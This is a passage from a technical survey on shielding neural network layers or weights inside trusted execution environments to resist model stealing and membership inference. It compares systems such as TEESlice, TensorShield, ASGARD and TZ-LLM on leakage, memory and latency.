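The low figure for the last layers also depends on how one measures leakage. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with three other measures: the attack that uses the surrogate's gradients and loss, the surrogate's accuracy gap, and its confidence gap. The gaps are how much more accurate and more confident the surrogate is on training records than on test records. Both are zero for a fully shielded model. The table averages the published results over the same twelve cases.

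| Measure of membership leakage | Last layers | First layers | Largest weights | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on confidence scores | 16.5% | 68.5% | 56.1% | 42.3% |
| Attack on gradients | 15.0% | 67.1% | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| Accuracy gap | 75.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Confidence gap | 91.8% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

Shielding the last layers is still the best strategy on all four measures, but removing the gaps takes nearly as large a shield as preventing theft. Both attacks can therefore fail on a surrogate that still behaves differently on training records, as the confidence attack did against SOTER. A small remaining gap may be tolerable, since an attacker who knows the records' true labels and exploits a gap of two percentage points would be only 51% accurate. An owner who relies on the 16.5% figure should at least check the size of the remaining gap.

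### The answer changes with the model and the data

The share of computation an owner must shield to match full protection follows no clear pattern. To protect AlexNet against model stealing by shielding its last layers, the owner has to run 100% of the computation in the TEE for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39.44% for STL-10 and UTKFace. The 39.44% covers the last two convolutional layers and the classifier.

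The number of classes can't explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten. Part of it may be noise, because SOTER and ShadowNet also had unusually low stealing scores in the STL-10 case.

The share that must be shielded can also differ greatly between smaller and larger networks of the same type. Against membership inference on CIFAR-100, the last-layer share rose from 23.97% for ResNet18 to 55.49% for ResNet34. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 9.03% for VGG16 to 28.42% for VGG19. The share for random intermediate layers ranged from 0.10% to 83.89% across the twenty cases.

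Sun and colleagues found similar variation when they tested TensorShield in 2025. As they shielded more layers from either end of a network, the attacker's accuracy fell differently across datasets. When they shielded the last layers of ResNet18, the accuracy curves for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differed markedly from the one for STL-10. Their attacks closely follow the benchmark's, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but they trained different victim models and included two networks that the benchmark lacks.

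Zhang and colleagues consider a search for every combination of model and dataset to require too much computation, and for a researcher looking for a general rule it probably does. But a company with one model to release needs only one search, which it can run on its own servers before release. TensorShield's shortcut, which estimates how well a shield works from the first few passes of the simulated attack, reduces the computation further.

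### What a share of computation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues measured overhead by the share of computation because it does not depend on the device. When they tested this measure on Occlum, which runs ordinary programs inside an SGX enclave, inference time rose steadily with the share, whether they shielded the last layers, the first layers or the largest weights. This supports using the share to compare two shields of the same kind on one machine. It is less reliable for comparing different kinds of shield, because they also differ in memory use and in how often data cross the enclave boundary.

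Ranking the strategies by memory instead of arithmetic can reverse their order. Shielding the last two blocks of ResNet18 was enough to stop the membership attack in all four cases. Those blocks do 24% of the network's arithmetic, but their weights need 32 MiB, too much for the HiKey board used in DarkneTZ. The table compares this shield with the effective shields that start at the input end.

| Dataset | First-layer shield: share of computation | First-layer shield: memory for weights | Last-layer shield: share of computation | Last-layer shield: memory for weights |
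|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.54% | 6 MiB | 23.97% | 32 MiB |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.52% | 25 MiB | 23.97% | 32 MiB |
| STL-10 | 76.03% | 11 MiB | 23.97% | 32 MiB |
| UTKFace | 38.55% | 1.4 MiB | 23.97% | 32 MiB |

Shielding the first layers takes less memory for weights than shielding the last layers in every case, though it requires much more arithmetic. Activations would add to the memory needed for both, and would add more for the first layers when the images are large. An owner with plenty of time and little secure memory might therefore prefer to shield the first layers, even to protect training records. Loading a late convolution in pieces, as Yang and colleagues did on the Raspberry Pi, would reduce the memory needed for the last layers.

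The share also does not include the time spent moving data. A block of consecutive layers at one end of the network requires one main crossing between the TEE and the normal world, while scattered layers or weights require many. Masking makes each crossing slower.

Sun and colleagues timed these steps for ResNet18 on the HiKey 960. They included GroupCover, which disguises every convolution and runs it on the phone-class GPU, and Occlumency, which runs the whole network in the TEE.

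| Images | System | Calculation | Communication | Masking | Total, including other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32×32 | GroupCover | 0.497 s | 0.023 s | 0.403 s | 0.926 s |
| CIFAR-100, 32×32 | Occlumency | 0.219 s | none | none | 0.299 s |
| CIFAR-100, 32×32 | TensorShield | 0.122 s | 0.002 s | none | 0.124 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 224×224 | Occlumency | 3.741 s | none | none | 3.821 s |
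| Tiny ImageNet, 224×224 | TensorShield | 0.381 s | 0.056 s | 0.364 s | 0.863 s |

Masking took far longer than communication. With small images, the processor inside the TEE was also faster than the GPU, so running everything in the TEE took a third of the time that GroupCover needed. The assumption that the GPU is 30 times faster than the TEE comes from larger machines. A designer who applies it to a small board may send work to the GPU that would finish sooner in the TEE.

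### Training first and dividing later

Zhang and colleagues blame the poor results on fine-tuning the whole network before deciding what to hide. In their view, a better rule for choosing layers can't solve the problem, because training has already spread private information through all the weights.

TEESlice reverses the order by separating private weights from public ones before training. The owner keeps a public model unchanged and adds small private connections, called slices, between nearby layers. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the public layer it accompanies. Training adjusts only the slices and gives each an importance score. The owner repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices run in the TEE with steps such as ReLU, while the GPU runs the public layers on masked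 activations. A thief who copies everything outside the TEE gets only the public model.

TEESlice's slices needed an average of 4.95% of the computation over the twelve cases, and the same shield protects against both attacks. The measured speedup was smaller than that share suggests. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the share was 3.80%, a desktop with SGX classified 63.81 images per second, compared with 7.67 for a fully shielded model and 288.56 with no shield. Data transfer took 36% of TEESlice's time on average, and the non-linear steps took another 21%. Accuracy determines how many slices remain, rather than the optimisation used for the other strategies, and the thief's score is not always close to the baseline. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 30.87%, against 14.62% with full shielding, probably because of the thief's different architecture.

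#### Can careful selection after training work?

The diagnosis explains why leakage is possible, but a weight can carry a trace of private data without helping an attacker much. The experiments also tested only about ten or fewer shields per strategy, out of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible for ResNet18's 18 weighted layers. The failure of four simple rules therefore does not show that every selection must fail.

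TensorShield is the main evidence that a strategy can start from a finished model and still protect it well by shielding few weights. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, it came close to full protection while hiding only about 8% of the weights. This implies that most of the exposed weights gave little help to the attacker it was tested against.

There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. The designers tuned the shield to the attack they tested, and their ResNet18 was only 60.72% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.94% for the benchmark's ResNet18, so a thief had less to gain. Careful selection after training can probably come close to full protection against an attack the owner has simulated. With TEESlice, the owner doesn't have to guess which attack someone will run on the exposed weights, because those weights were already public.

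The choice often depends on whether the owner can still control how the model is trained. TEESlice requires that control and can lower accuracy. ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, although the average drop was small. Sun and colleagues designed TensorShield for owners who want to protect an already trained model without changing it.

Dividing the model before training can still leave a choice of which parts to shield. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider large models whose private training is all in LoRA adapters. Putting every adapter in the TEE causes too much delay because activations must move in and out for each one, so their system shields only selected adapters and shrinks them. *AegisGuard* reports a surrogate accuracy of about 39%, the same as with full shielding, with two to three times less delay and a quarter of the secure memory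 of earlier partial shields.

### Shielding the whole model

If the TEE can use a fast accelerator, the owner may not have to choose layers at all. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made this work on the RK3588S, a commodity Android chip with an NPU. It uses virtualisation, in which a small layer of software below the operating system controls which memory and devices each program can reach. This layer gives the TEE direct access to the NPU and keeps Android out. The whole network then runs inside the TEE, leaving nothing private in the normal world for an attacker to copy.

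Moon and colleagues also planned the computation so that the protected program leaves the TEE less often, since each exit takes time. *ASGARD* reports a negligible increase in inference time. The system required no changes to the proprietary software from Arm or the chip's maker, which matters for existing devices because earlier ways of bringing an accelerator into TrustZone often required changes to closed-source drivers.

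Two systems for language models let the protected model and ordinary apps take turns on the NPU. In *TZ-LLM*, the normal world keeps the full driver, and the TEE has a small one that only launches protected jobs. Before such a job starts, the TEE's driver blocks new ordinary jobs, waits for running ones to finish, and then lets the NPU read secure memory. This order ensures that no ordinary job is still running when the secure memory becomes readable.

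*FlexServe* reuses the ordinary driver instead of adding a second one. While the NPU is working on a protected model, a monitor removes the NPU's control registers from the memory the main operating system can reach. The monitor also runs the driver in an isolated sandbox and restricts the NPU to the protected memory pages. Once the protected job finishes, the phone can use the same NPU for other apps.

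A language model of several gigabytes also has to fit in secure memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues, who designed TZ-LLM, describe a trade-off between saving memory and answering quickly. Their system restores the parameters in a pipeline, so the phone does not have to hold all of them in secure memory between requests.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 and H200 server GPUs as supporting one TEE that covers both the processor and the GPU, with encrypted traffic between them. A company that rents such a server can run the whole model inside the TEE and has little reason to expose any layers. For ordinary users, the obstacle is price. Li and colleagues put an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU without a TEE.

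#### Where a choice is still necessary

Desktop computers with consumer GPUs are the clearest remaining case for a partial shield. They can have a TEE on the processor and a much faster GPU outside it, as the benchmark assumes. Intel's TDX can encrypt up to 1 TB of memory, according to Zhang and colleagues, but the extra memory does not make the processor as fast as the GPU.

Existing consumer devices have little memory and few ways to extend their TEEs. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists newer Arm designs that set no fixed limit on secure memory, such as the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Microcontrollers may have no accelerator worth protecting, and their secure memory is too small for most networks.

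A wider TEE also adds software that the owner has to trust. Xie and colleagues counted 192,114 lines of code in TrustZone's trusted firmware and 242,849 in the TEE's operating system, before adding any application. Drivers for an accelerator add more. A flaw in this code could expose a fully shielded model as easily as a partly shielded one. Moon and colleagues removed unnecessary code from the platform and the application for this reason.

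Whether a developer must leave some weights outside the TEE may depend on access to the device's system software. A phone maker can install a monitor or virtualisation layer that puts the NPU under the TEE's control, but a company that only publishes an app usually has to rely on what the manufacturer provides. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* lists several other such designs, including StrongBox, which extends TrustZone to a phone's GPU, and Devlore, which gives CCA's protected virtual machines access to other devices. Until phones offer these features to ordinary developers, an app maker who needs the GPU or NPU will have to decide which weights to leave outside the TEE.
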